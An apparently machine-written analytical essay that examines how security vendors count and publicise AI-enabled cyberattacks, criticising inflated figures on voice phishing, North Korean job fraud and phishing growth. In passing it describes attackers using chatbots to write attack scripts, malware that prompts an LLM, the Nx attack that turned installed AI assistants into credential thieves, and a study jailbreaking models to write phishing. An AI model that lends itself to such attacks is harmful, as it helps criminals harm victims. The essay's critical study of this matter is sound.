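# Cybersecurity vendors' reports on AI-enabled attacks, and whether their incentives distort them

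## How threat reports are made and how vendors detect attackers' use of AI

A threat report is a security vendor's public account of the attacks it has seen, usually over the past year. Vendors sell security products or services, and those that publish threat reports include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Darktrace, Mandiant (Google's incident investigation business) and the telecoms company Verizon. Most of the reports are free. They are aimed mainly at the people who run security in large organizations and decide what to buy, but journalists, officials and company boards also use the figures, partly because they have few other sources. There is no complete count of cyberattacks, because many victims don't disclose them and some never find out.

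Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, vendors have given more and more space in their reports to attackers' use of generative AI, which produces text, code, images or audio. Large language models (LLMs), the kind that produces text and code, get most of the attention. Vendors, many of which sell AI-based defenses, usually say that attackers' use of these tools is rising fast. How far a figure supports that claim depends on where the data came from and how the vendor decided that AI was involved.

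### Where the numbers come from

Most of the counts come from telemetry, the activity data that a vendor's software sends back from customers' systems: which programs started, which accounts logged in, and which machines connected to each other. CrowdStrike's *2024 Global Threat Report* (2024) draws on trillions of such events from the company's Falcon software, and on analysts who search them for intruders. With telemetry, a vendor can count and time the intrusions on the machines it watches. One popular measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another.

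Vendors can't see what happens on machines that don't run the software. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, notes that routers and the appliances through which remote staff connect typically lack this kind of monitoring (Kutscher, 2026). Some intruders stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in was gone long before anyone looked for it. The gap is more basic for AI use, because telemetry comes from the victim's machines and an attacker can consult a chatbot on their own machine.

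Incident response, the paid investigation and clean-up of a break-in, covers fewer cases but in far more detail. Mandiant's report draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. Investigators can read recovered files, reconstruct the intruder's steps and sometimes establish what the intruder was looking for. But a case reaches them only if the victim noticed something and thought it serious enough to call for help. Mandiant will probably never hear of an attack that was stopped in the first ten minutes by the victim's security operations center (SOC), the team or service that monitors alerts and responds to them.

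A percentage based on a vendor's own cases may not cover all of them. Mandiant reported that voice phishing (vishing), the use of deceptive phone calls to obtain passwords, money or access, accounted for 11% of initial break-ins in 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, that figure excludes investigations in which Mandiant could not identify how the attackers got in.

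Opinion surveys are a different kind of evidence. For Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a research firm conducted an online survey of 1,540 security staff in 14 countries in October and November 2025, all at organizations of 500 people or more. It found that 73% said AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organization, and 87% agreed that AI was significantly increasing the sophistication and success rate of malware. Respondents know how worried they are and what they plan to spend. But the 87% figure measures their beliefs about malware, because they can't observe its success rate worldwide and may be unable to tell which of last month's attacks involved AI.

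Surveys can track beliefs quite well if the question stays the same. The share of Darktrace's respondents who agreed that they were not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and was 46% in 2026. These figures are informative about confidence among security staff, but they provide almost no evidence of what attackers were doing. *Command & Control*, a 2014 review of malware research, described surveys and vendor telemetry as the two traditional sources of data on cyberattacks, and warned that surveys lean towards large companies, which have the resources to answer.

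### Why customers are not a random sample

This matters more because a vendor's customers aren't representative of organizations in general. They chose to buy protection, could afford it, and cluster in certain countries and industries. In 2023, North America accounted for 61% of the "interactive intrusions" CrowdStrike observed, in which a person works by hand inside the victim's network, while Africa accounted for 1%. Some of that gap presumably reflects attackers' preference for rich targets and some reflects where CrowdStrike has customers, but it is impossible to tell from the percentages alone how much each contributes.

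Two vendors tracking the same attackers can also have very different data. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors' indicators, the technical traces defenders use to recognize a group's activity, for 22 attacking groups. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) summarizes the result as marginal to no overlap. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), citing research with full access to two leading vendors' paid feeds, puts the overlap at 2.5 to 4.0 percent. If each vendor sees only a small and different part of attackers' activity, a trend in one vendor's data may not extend beyond that part.

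Pooling cases from many organizations helps. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigation firms, police forces and insurers, and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Its statisticians still describe their work as biased sampling. Ransomware (malware that locks up a victim's data for ransom) was present in 48% of the breaches, but in an appendix the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading this as a 48% chance of being hit. The data include only attacks that succeeded, were noticed, met Verizon's quality criteria and were in a contributor's records.

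A skewed sample can still show a trend if the mix of customers, the detection software and the definitions stay the same from year to year. A growing company that improves its product every few months is unlikely to meet these conditions.

### How an investigator infers that an attacker used AI

Attackers do not label their work, so an investigator has to reason from traces. CrowdStrike's 2024 report contains two cases that are worth taking slowly, because the traces are so different. (CrowdStrike gives each group a two-word name. The second word is SPIDER for criminals and CHOLLIMA for North Koreans; FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, for instance, is a North Korean group whose members obtain remote jobs under false identities.)

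In February 2023 CrowdStrike investigated a ransomware incident involving a criminal group it calls INDRIK SPIDER. The group had broken into the victim's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and copied credentials out of it. CrowdStrike found in the logs that the intruders had visited ChatGPT while working in the Azure control panel. They had also searched Google, Bing and the code-sharing site GitHub for ways to extract the credentials. CrowdStrike concluded that the group was new to the cloud and was using generative AI to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

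The intruders almost certainly opened ChatGPT, but the record of their visit doesn't show what they asked. CrowdStrike writes that they were "presumably" trying to learn to navigate Azure, which is a good guess given the timing. Whether the answer helped is unknown. The group was also using two search engines and GitHub to look for answers during the same operation, and might have managed just as well with those.

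In the other case, the evidence was the style of a script. In the second half of 2023, a group that CrowdStrike calls SCATTERED SPIDER broke into a North American financial company and ran a script to download an identifier for every user account. The group could then use a backdoor it had already planted to log in as any of those users. The script was in PowerShell, Microsoft's language for automating administrative tasks, and each command had one comment before it explaining the step and a new line after it. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed that this layout matched the output of Llama 2 70B, an LLM released by Meta, and concluded that the group "likely relied on an LLM" to write the script.

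This is much weaker. A pattern is evidence of AI authorship only to the extent that it appears more often in LLM-written scripts than in human ones, and CrowdStrike gives no rate for either. People who write tutorials comment their code the same way, and LLMs learned to write code from human examples. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes an automated detector that relied on surface style and made errors in both directions. It classified a terse one-line human function as machine-written, and a heavily commented function by OpenAI's GPT-4 as human-written because the comments resembled a tutorial.

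Larger tests had similar results. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples from people and from 77 models, and trained detectors on some of them. They found that the detectors' performance was "far below practical usability", particularly on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program and on code that a person and a model had produced together. Their nine languages did not include PowerShell. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate in the worst language was about ten times the overall rate, and that verdicts on single lines or blocks were much less reliable than verdicts on whole files.

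A human analyst who knows a group's earlier scripts may well do better than these detectors. But given the evidence CrowdStrike published, "possibly" would have been a better word than "likely". The resemblance to Llama 2 is also no reason to think the group used that particular model.

In a case from Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026), by contrast, analysts had the attacker's working files and did not need to infer AI use from comment style. In May 2026, they found an unauthorized device inside a customer's network that contained the attacker's entire development setup. About a dozen AI agents, run through a commercial coding assistant, were writing attack tools and testing them against security products, including those of Sophos and CrowdStrike. The agents had produced nearly 80 modules, and the same operator later deployed ransomware and stole data. Even so, the analysts found no sign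 of AI inside the malware that the attacker deployed, and the evidence did not fully support the success rate claimed in the agents' notes. Sophos also estimated that AI cut weeks of work to days, but it did not base this on a comparison with a human developer doing the same job.

A vendor with a large volume of material can use statistics to estimate how much of it was written by AI. For Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company to analyze unwanted and malicious messages from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained a detector of AI-written text and assumed that people had written nearly everything sent before ChatGPT's release. They could therefore treat any messages flagged from that period as false alarms, which gave them an error rate to compare with later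 results. The SCATTERED SPIDER case lacks this comparison. The method's weakness is that it assumes human-written spam has not drifted since 2022 towards the style the detector picks up. It also estimates only the share of messages written by AI and can't show with certainty whether AI wrote a particular message.

### Why AI use goes unseen

Vendors probably miss attackers' use of AI at least as often as they report it falsely. CrowdStrike reported that in 2023 it had only rarely observed generative AI in the development or execution of intrusions, but added that its view was "likely incomplete". It said this might be because it had few observations to work from, because AI-generated material can lack any mark of its origin, or because attackers hide the evidence. In 2026, Sophos called its workshop case unusual because the attacker had left the tools on a device that analysts could examine.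 It wrote that in many incidents AI help is invisible in telemetry, and that the true prevalence is likely higher than any vendor can directly demonstrate.

AI providers' own records suggest why. A provider has the requests themselves, so it doesn't have to guess from style whether an attacker used AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 574 (69%) had sought help with developing attack capabilities, nearly always malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used the model to move through a victim's network. Attackers can develop malware before an attack and far from the victim, whose telemetry will contain at most the finished program. These accounts are not a random sample either, because they include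 only users whom one company caught and whose activity was recorded in enough detail for the researchers to classify.

Sophos therefore seems right to conclude that the true figure is higher, but it doesn't estimate how much higher. There could be twice as many invisible cases as visible ones, or fifty times as many, so the gap doesn't support any particular estimate. The gap may also change size, because investigators who look harder for AI find more of it even if attackers' use of it hasn't changed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

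### Three questions for any figure

A reader can test a statistic about AI-enabled attacks by asking what the vendor counted, how it established that the attackers used AI, and what evidence it has that AI caused any reported change.

Vendors may count attempts, successful break-ins, messages, victims or groups. CrowdStrike, for example, calls an attacking group an "AI-enabled adversary" if it has used AI anywhere in its operations, so an attack by such a group may not have involved AI. Evidence of AI use ranges in strength from recovered working files to a code comment that looks AI-generated, and is sometimes only a survey respondent's impression.

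Causation is the hardest of the three, because attackers' use of AI can rise without a matching rise in harm. Verizon reports that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled, but the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Its analysts suggest that AI may not be making phishing against organizations more successful, though they cannot measure fraud against private individuals.

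A vendor's count of AI-enabled attacks can rise because it has more customers or has new ways of detecting AI use. Suppose a vendor finds signs of AI in 20 intrusions one year and 60 the next, and announces that AI-enabled attacks have risen by 200%. Its customer base has also grown, and the total number of intrusions it saw rose from 1,000 to 1,200, so the share with signs of AI rose from 2% to 5%, which is still a large increase. But in the second year the vendor also began searching browser logs for visits to chatbots, and it found 30 of the 60 cases only through that check. Without it, the share would have been 2.5%.

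Now suppose that attackers stole data in 6 of the 60 intrusions with signs of AI and in 114 of the other 1,140. Both rates are 10%, so they give no indication that AI made the attackers more successful. If the first rate were 20%, AI would be only one possible explanation, because the groups that adopt new tools early may already have been more capable.

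## CrowdStrike's claims about AI, voice phishing and North Korean workers

CrowdStrike publishes two major threat reports a year. The Global Threat Report usually appears in February and covers the previous calendar year, while the Threat Hunting Report appears in August and covers the twelve months to the end of June. The company promotes them with press releases, download pages and blog posts, which many more people probably read than the reports themselves. These promotional texts have repeatedly made stronger claims about AI than the reports, and the reports' forewords tend to make stronger claims than their chapters.

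### The 2024 report and its download page

In its 2024 report, CrowdStrike wrote that it had rarely seen generative AI in intrusions during 2023. But on the report's download page, CrowdStrike (2024) wrote that groups like SCATTERED SPIDER were using new techniques "to break in faster", with the help of generative AI. The techniques it listed were phishing, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and buying stolen credentials.

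The report's evidence that SCATTERED SPIDER used AI is the PowerShell script that an LLM may have written, which the group ran only after breaking in. In another chapter, CrowdStrike explained that the group usually got in by sending deceptive text messages, phoning employees and help desks, and hijacking employees' phone numbers to receive their login codes. A competent criminal can do all of this without AI.

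CrowdStrike also wrote on the download page that trends in 2023 "already prove AI was often used for social engineering". The examples in the report's AI section only weakly support "often". One is a Chinese influence campaign that probably used AI-generated images on social media, and another is a group of activist hackers that tried to use AI to build a tool for spamming pro-Azerbaijan messages. The report itself also contains an overstatement. On the same page as the cautious passage, CrowdStrike wrote that generative AI had "massively democratized computing to improve adversary operations".

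### The 442% rise in voice phishing

In a February 2025 press release, CrowdStrike (2025) was much more specific, writing that AI-driven phishing and impersonation had "fueled a 442% increase in voice phishing" between the first and second halves of 2024.

The number comes from a monthly chart in CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025). The company's threat hunters detected 49 voice phishing intrusions from January to June and 266 from July to December, 5.43 times as many. The increase started late and from a very low base. The monthly count was 2 in January, 11 in July and 10 in August, then rose to 33 in September and 93 in December.

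CrowdStrike tracked at least six similar campaigns in which callers posed as IT staff and persuaded employees to open a remote support session, often with Quick Assist, a Microsoft tool for controlling another person's computer. In at least four of them, the attackers first sent the employee thousands of junk emails so that a call about a spam problem would seem natural. A trick that works and is easy to copy could produce a curve like this on its own. CrowdStrike attributed the wider move to deceiving people partly to better security software on computers, which had made other ways in harder.

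CrowdStrike doesn't mention AI in its voice phishing chapter. It does report that criminals were advertising on forums for English speakers who knew the remote-control software and had experience running support sessions. This is some evidence that the callers were human, since a gang with a convincing artificial caller would have less need to hire people. AI could still have helped in other ways, such as finding out who worked in which department, but CrowdStrike didn't report any such use in these campaigns.

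CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2025) also treats voice phishing and AI separately. It gives the 442% figure alongside its description of callers posing as IT staff, and covers AI under a later heading.

The full report does describe deepfakes in its AI chapter. In February 2024, fraudsters used video clones of a company's chief financial officer and other employees to obtain a $25.6 million transfer. In May, according to industry reporting that CrowdStrike cited, someone impersonated the chief executive of a professional services firm, apparently with a cloned voice, and asked for payments. These cases show that AI impersonation can be very expensive for the victim. They can't explain the 442% rise, though, because both happened in the first half of the year, before the rise, and both were attempts to get a payment rather than access to a network.

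CrowdStrike's publicity therefore seems to have added the link between AI and the 442% increase in voice phishing. The report's foreword lists the growth of voice phishing and the use of AI in fake job applications as separate points, and the press release may simply have merged two findings about social engineering. The merged version then spread, and HSToday's *442 increase in vishing in 2024 report states* reproduced the sentence about AI under a headline that cites the report.

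CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) counted more voice phishing attacks in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 to 2025 at 134%, which would mean roughly 740 intrusions if the company was still counting the same way. The number then doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike offered three reasons for the technique's popularity, none of which involved AI: it avoids running malicious code on monitored machines, a person on the phone is more persuasive than an email, and a call leaves investigators little to examine. In its August 2026 press release, CrowdStrike (2026) reported the latest doubling without attributing it to AI.

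CrowdStrike noted that security teams can't detect the calls themselves and have to look for what happens afterwards, such as the attacker registering a new phone for the victim's account. The whole series therefore leaves out most failed calls, and better detection can raise the total.

### How the North Korean job fraud works

CrowdStrike's case for AI use is stronger with FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, which it called the most AI-proficient of the groups it tracks. The group runs two frauds. In one, it poses as an employer and sends software developers a coding test containing hidden malware. In the other, its members pose as developers and get hired.

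The second fraud begins with a stolen or invented identity and a matching online persona. In 2024, according to CrowdStrike, the group created LinkedIn profiles with AI-generated text and photos. The operative applies for remote programming jobs and must pass a video interview. Many candidates seemed to be getting their answers from another source, which CrowdStrike thought was probably an LLM.

Once the operative is hired, the employer posts a company laptop to a helper whose address fits the false identity. The helper runs a "laptop farm", a collection of such machines kept for workers who are really abroad. CrowdStrike found farms in Illinois, New York, Texas and Florida. The operative has remote-control software installed on the laptop, does the job through it and collects the salary. Some operatives also stole code or other company secrets, but most appeared to want the pay.

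AI helps with the parts of the fraud that depend on language, appearance and programming skill. A worker with poor English can use it to write a good application, and a coding assistant can help a weak programmer keep the job. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and GitHub Copilot among the group's tools, along with messaging services that have AI features for managing several accounts at once. According to CrowdStrike, the group later created fake companies with AI-generated websites. But a person still has to receive the laptop and keep it online.

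### From 304 incidents to 320 companies

For 2024, CrowdStrike counted 304 incidents involving FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. Nearly 40% of them, or about 120, were insider operations using fake employees. Six months later, CrowdStrike wrote that the group's insiders had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the twelve months to June 2025, an increase of 220%. That implies about 100 companies in the year before.

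The two totals are similar but measure different things. The 304 includes the malware attacks on developers, while the 320 covers only companies with fake employees. The two periods also overlap in the second half of 2024. The closest comparison is between about 120 insider incidents and 320 companies, but one figure counts incidents and the other counts companies. SiliconANGLE (2025) used a third unit, reporting more than 320 "insider threat operations".

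CrowdStrike's description of AI's role changed faster than its numbers. In February 2025, it wrote that the group's operatives were "occasionally" using generative AI to deceive recruiters, and in the executive summary that they had made fake LinkedIn profiles with AI "in some cases". It used stronger wording in the same report's foreword, where it wrote that AI had "enabled" the group to create convincing candidates. By August, CrowdStrike was attributing the 320 infiltrations to the use of AI "at every stage of the hiring and employment process".

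In its August press release, CrowdStrike (2025) went further, claiming that the group had used AI to "automate every phase" of the scheme. The laptop farms show that not every phase was automated, even if the group used AI in each one. In the report, CrowdStrike also wrote that operatives "reportedly" used real-time deepfakes in interviews, which suggests that it was relying on other people's accounts. In the press release, it presented the deepfake interviews as fact. It was more careful in a blog post about the same report, where it kept the word "reportedly" (CrowdStrike, 2025).

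There is no serious doubt that the scheme exists, and it is older than the current AI tools. The US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI issued a joint warning about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The US Justice Department later prosecuted Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran a laptop farm in her home and helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Her operation ran from 2020 to 2023, and ChatGPT did not exist for about the first two years. The fraud could therefore reach hundreds of companies without the tools that CrowdStrike credits for the scheme's growth.

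AI may still have made the scheme grow faster. A worker with a coding assistant can quite plausibly hold more jobs than one without. To show that AI sped up the growth, CrowdStrike would need something like the number of jobs per worker before and after the tools arrived, or the success rate of applications with and without AI. A count of infiltrated companies can't separate AI's effect from other causes. North Korea may have assigned more people to the scheme, and employers who had read the warnings may have started checking their remote staff. When CrowdStrike predicted in February 2025 that the operations would continue, its reasons were the group's success, its high level of activity and the small effect of US indictments. The 220% increase is reasonable evidence that CrowdStrike was finding many more fake workers, but it is weak evidence that AI was the reason.

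### The 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries"

CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, which became the best-known figure of 2026. A group gets that label for any use of AI, which raises the question of whether the 89% refers only to attacks in which the group used AI or to all of its attacks.

CrowdStrike doesn't say which intrusions it counted as AI threats. Its chart of AI threats gives growth rates for four groups, including a 134% rise for PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware group. Later in the report, in a passage about ransomware, CrowdStrike wrote that it had observed 198 intrusions by PUNK SPIDER in 2025, also a rise of 134%, which implies about 85 in 2024. Because the two growth rates are identical, CrowdStrike most likely counted all of the group's intrusions as AI threats.

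FAMOUS CHOLLIMA seems to fit the same pattern. In the February press release, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that the group's activity had more than doubled, and the only other rate above 100% in the chart is 109%. This is still an inference, because PUNK SPIDER might have used AI in the same share of its intrusions in both years, even all of them, and the two rates would then match anyway. But CrowdStrike describes PUNK SPIDER's AI use in terms of particular scripts. Some, generated by Google's Gemini, extracted passwords from backup databases, and others, probably generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek, shut down database services and destroyed evidence.

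The meaning of the 89% depends heavily on this distinction. Suppose a group carried out 85 attacks in 2024, none of them using AI, and 198 in 2025, of which 20 used a script from a chatbot. If CrowdStrike counts every attack by the group, the rise is 133%, but only 20 of the 113 additional attacks involved AI.

Groups that attack more often also give investigators more chances to find an AI-written script, so busy and growing groups are more likely to be labelled AI-enabled. CrowdStrike wrote that most groups that had adopted AI increased their attacks, but it did not give a comparable growth rate for groups without the label. The closest substitute is the growth in all intrusions. Intrusions in which a person worked by hand inside the network grew 27% in the year to June 2025. The figure for the year to June 2026 was about 4%, but the method had changed. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds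 AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) noted that the company now includes automated attacks. On these numbers, the AI-enabled groups probably grew faster than the rest. That could be because AI helped them, or because CrowdStrike was more likely to notice AI in groups that were growing.

CrowdStrike had already used the label "AI-enabled adversary" in an August 2025 infographic, which described the 320 companies as victims of one. Most readers will have seen the 89% figure without the word "adversaries". The subheading of the 2026 press release was "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", although the text below it correctly referred to the activity of AI-enabled adversaries. That August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) said that "AI-enabled cyber threats" had surged by 89%.

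### What AI did in the attacks of 2025

The AI chapter of the 2026 report is much more sober than the foreword, titled "The Age of the AI Adversary Begins". In the chapter, CrowdStrike wrote that AI mainly improves established techniques and has not created new kinds of attack. Less skilled attackers often make mistakes with AI output because they can't recognize its errors. Some attackers had run operations with AI agents that needed little human oversight, but evidently not at scale.

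The best example of this caution is CrowdStrike's analysis of LAMEHUG, malware that the Russian state group FANCY BEAR used against Ukrainian government bodies in mid-2025. LAMEHUG sent prewritten prompts over the internet to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available Chinese LLM. One prompt asked for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another asked for commands to copy the user's documents into a folder. Ordinary malware contains such commands itself. Leaving them out may help an attacker get past security software that searches files for known instructions, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware, and considered the campaign an experiment. The press release listed LAMEHUG as evidence that AI use by states and criminals was accelerating, but left out that assessment.

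CrowdStrike similarly changed its description of an August 2025 attack on software developers. Attackers uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, to a public code library. The code tried to use AI assistants already installed on the victim's machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike reported that it had helped more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code. In its press release, it said instead that attackers had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organizations. But the code can run on a machine that has no AI assistant, and CrowdStrike didn't say how many of the affected machines had one.

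CrowdStrike also changed its example of AI-built malware. In August 2025, it named two programs, Funklocker and SparkCat, as early proof that such malware was in use. Its 2026 report gives fairly specific evidence for Funklocker. The program shares encryption flaws with another ransomware program, and CrowdStrike traced those flaws to templates from WormGPT, an AI model without the usual safeguards. The report instead describes SparkCat as using AI to read the text in a victim's images and choose which ones to steal, which is not evidence that AI wrote it.

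In its August 2026 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike wrote that detection leads triggered by AI agents were "tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". In the press release, it wrote that they "grew at" 2.5 times the rate. The first wording could mean that there were 2.5 times as many AI-triggered leads as human-triggered ones, while the second means that they were increasing 2.5 times as fast. Either way, a lead is only a signal for an analyst to check, and companies' own AI agents could set off many of them. CrowdStrike's hunting service produces more than 14 million leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications and alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

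## Figures on phishing surges and faster break-ins

Other vendors had reported large rises and linked them to AI before CrowdStrike did. In the eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, two email security vendors announced steep increases in phishing, and people soon cited one of their figures as a measure of ChatGPT's effect. By 2026, vendors favoured speed as evidence. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both reported that intruders were moving through networks much faster than before, and both linked this to AI.

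### Phishing counts since ChatGPT

The earliest figure came from Darktrace. Heinemeyer (2023), in *Cyber Security Threats*, reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" across thousands of the company's email customers. Darktrace defined these as phishing emails whose language differs strongly in meaning and sentence structure from that of other phishing emails. People can write such emails without AI, so the figure measures the increase in unusual phishing emails, whether or not AI wrote them.

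The 135% figure also covers a very short period, comparing January 2023 with February 2023. Both months fall after ChatGPT's release, so neither can serve as a pre-ChatGPT baseline. *Preparing Security Defenses For the AI Cyber Attack Era* (Stockdale, 2023) explains in a footnote that the figure was an average change across customers' email systems, with some control for outliers. If Darktrace averaged each customer's percentage change, small customers could have had a large effect. Suppose one firm went from 2 unusual emails to 8 and another from 2,000 to 2,400. The average increase would be 160%, although the total rose by only about 20%.

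A single month-to-month change may also reflect one big campaign or the time of year. In an extreme case, Darktrace found in November 2026 that the daily volume of Black Friday phishing was more than 13 times October's.

Heinemeyer, then Darktrace's chief product officer, reported some changes that would fit attackers' use of ChatGPT. The total number of email attacks had stayed steady since its release, but the messages had become longer and more complex, and fewer of them relied on a malicious link. A change of tactics without AI would look much the same, because a scam that builds trust needs more words than one that relies on a link. According to IT Brew's *Phishers may already be using AI to improve their attacks*, Heinemeyer said that the firm could not demonstrate causation or correlation and didn't want to fuel AI hype.

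SlashNext, another email security vendor, published much larger numbers with less caution. In October 2023, it announced that malicious phishing messages had increased 1,265% since the fourth quarter of 2022, to about 14 times the earlier number (SlashNext, 2023). In May 2024, it put the increase since ChatGPT's launch at 4,151%, or about 43 times as many (SlashNext, 2024).

The figures for particular kinds of phishing give a rough check on these totals. In the 2023 announcement, credential phishing, which aims to steal passwords, rose 967%, to about 11 times its earlier level. Total phishing rose more than that, so some other kind must have grown faster. SlashNext classed 68% of phishing emails as business email compromise (BEC), in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. If that share held at the end of the period and all other phishing emails were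 credential phishing, BEC must have grown to about 16 times its earlier level. This is possible, but SlashNext gave no growth rate for BEC.

The 2024 figures are harder to reconcile. SlashNext reported that total threats rose 341% in six months, to about 4.4 times the earlier level, but that credential phishing rose only 217% and business email compromise (BEC) 29%. If BEC made up 68% of the messages at the start of those six months, everything else combined must have grown 11-fold, even though credential phishing roughly tripled. Attacks using QR codes were becoming more common, but they made up only 11% of malicious emails.

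SlashNext seems to have calculated the 4,151% by combining an 856% rise over twelve months with the 341% rise over the next six, since together they give about 42 times as many messages. But those twelve months largely overlap with the period for which it had earlier announced a 1,265% rise. A 1,265% rise means about 14 times as many messages, while an 856% rise means about 10 times as many. Either phishing fell by roughly 30% in late 2023 or SlashNext had changed what it was counting. It did not say in either announcement whether it had adjusted for growth in its own customer base.

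Other organizations' counts changed far less, or fell. CrowdStrike recorded a 15% fall in its spam index in 2023. Crouse (2025) noted in *CrowdStrike Security Report* that in 2024 the company found phishing less common than before. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, which Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) cite in *Engineered Persuasion* as a sign of high volume. If phishing everywhere had grown 43-fold since ChatGPT's release, the group's count for a quarter in late 2022 would have been only about 24,000. A chart in McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook* shows about two million phishing sites for 2022, or half a million a quarter.

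None of these counts directly refutes SlashNext's, because they measure different things. SlashNext counted malicious messages its own products detected in email and on phones. A spam index covers all unwanted email, much of it advertising. The Anti-Phishing Working Group mainly counts phishing websites, and criminals may promote one site in a dozen emails or in ten million. Francia and colleagues concluded that differences like these make it impossible to tell reliably whether phishing is becoming more targeted. Still, a 43-fold rise across the whole internet would very probably have shown up in the other counts, so SlashNext's figures are better read as a record of what one growing product caught.

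It is also unclear why ChatGPT would multiply the number of messages. A criminal who sends the same text to a million people only has to write it once. AI could help by producing many variants that filters don't recognize, but the number sent still depends on mailing software, hijacked accounts and lists of addresses.

The claim that ChatGPT caused the jump in phishing spread anyway. In its 2023 headline, SlashNext used the phrase "since the launch of ChatGPT" but also described a new era of cybercrime "fueled by generative AI", and its chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence". Security Boulevard stated outright in the headline of *SlashNext* (2023) that ChatGPT "led to" the jump. McKinsey similarly wrote, in a passage about generative AI, that phishing sites had surged 138% since ChatGPT launched, but its chart shows sustained growth from 2019.

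### The 54% and 12% click rates

AI could also make phishing worse by making each message more convincing. The usual evidence is a 54% click rate for phishing written by AI, against 12% for phishing written by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that produced these numbers, but the usual description leaves out the most relevant comparison.

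The researchers recruited 101 people through flyers and emails at universities, telling them to expect targeted marketing messages. They then assigned them at random to four groups of about 25:

- For one group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email. **54%** clicked on the link.
- For another, the tool did the same, but a person could correct its work. **56%** clicked.
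- The third group received an email by human experts, inviting students to apply for research projects. **54%** clicked.
- The control group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. **12%** clicked.

The human experts therefore did exactly as well as the AI. The gap between 54% and 12% separates messages designed for the reader from a generic one. The groups were also small, and the 12% figure represents three people out of 25. For the AI group, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 71%, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between AI and human experts in either direction.

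The AI did have an advantage in cost. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand for four targets, while the automated tool cost about four cents per email. The human experts had avoided this labour by writing one email for the whole group, which worked because everyone in it had some connection with a university. A shared email would probably work less well on randomly chosen office staff.

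Vendors and journalists often left out the comparison with human experts. CrowdStrike's *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks* gives 12% as the rate for "human-crafted phishing attempts", and Tech Newsday's *CrowdStrike’s 2025 Global Threat Outlook* (2025) calls them "human-written lures". Microsoft (2025) described the 12% group more accurately as "standard attempts", but its annual threat report presented the result as part of a change in phishing over the past year and identified the experiment only in an endnote. Many readers will have assumed that Microsoft had measured real attacks. Microsoft also repeated the finding, from an economic model, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

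The comparison with people seems to have shifted in AI's favour. In an earlier study with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, against 69–79% for emails that people designed with the V-Triad, a method for making a message credible and relevant. A year later, AI-written emails did as well as those written by people. The journal version of the later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same four results for 101 participants, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

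Results also vary a great deal with the audience and the message, so the 54% figure is not a general click rate for AI phishing. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing on 108 senior volunteers and compromised 11% of them, close to the rate for the spam in the earlier experiment.

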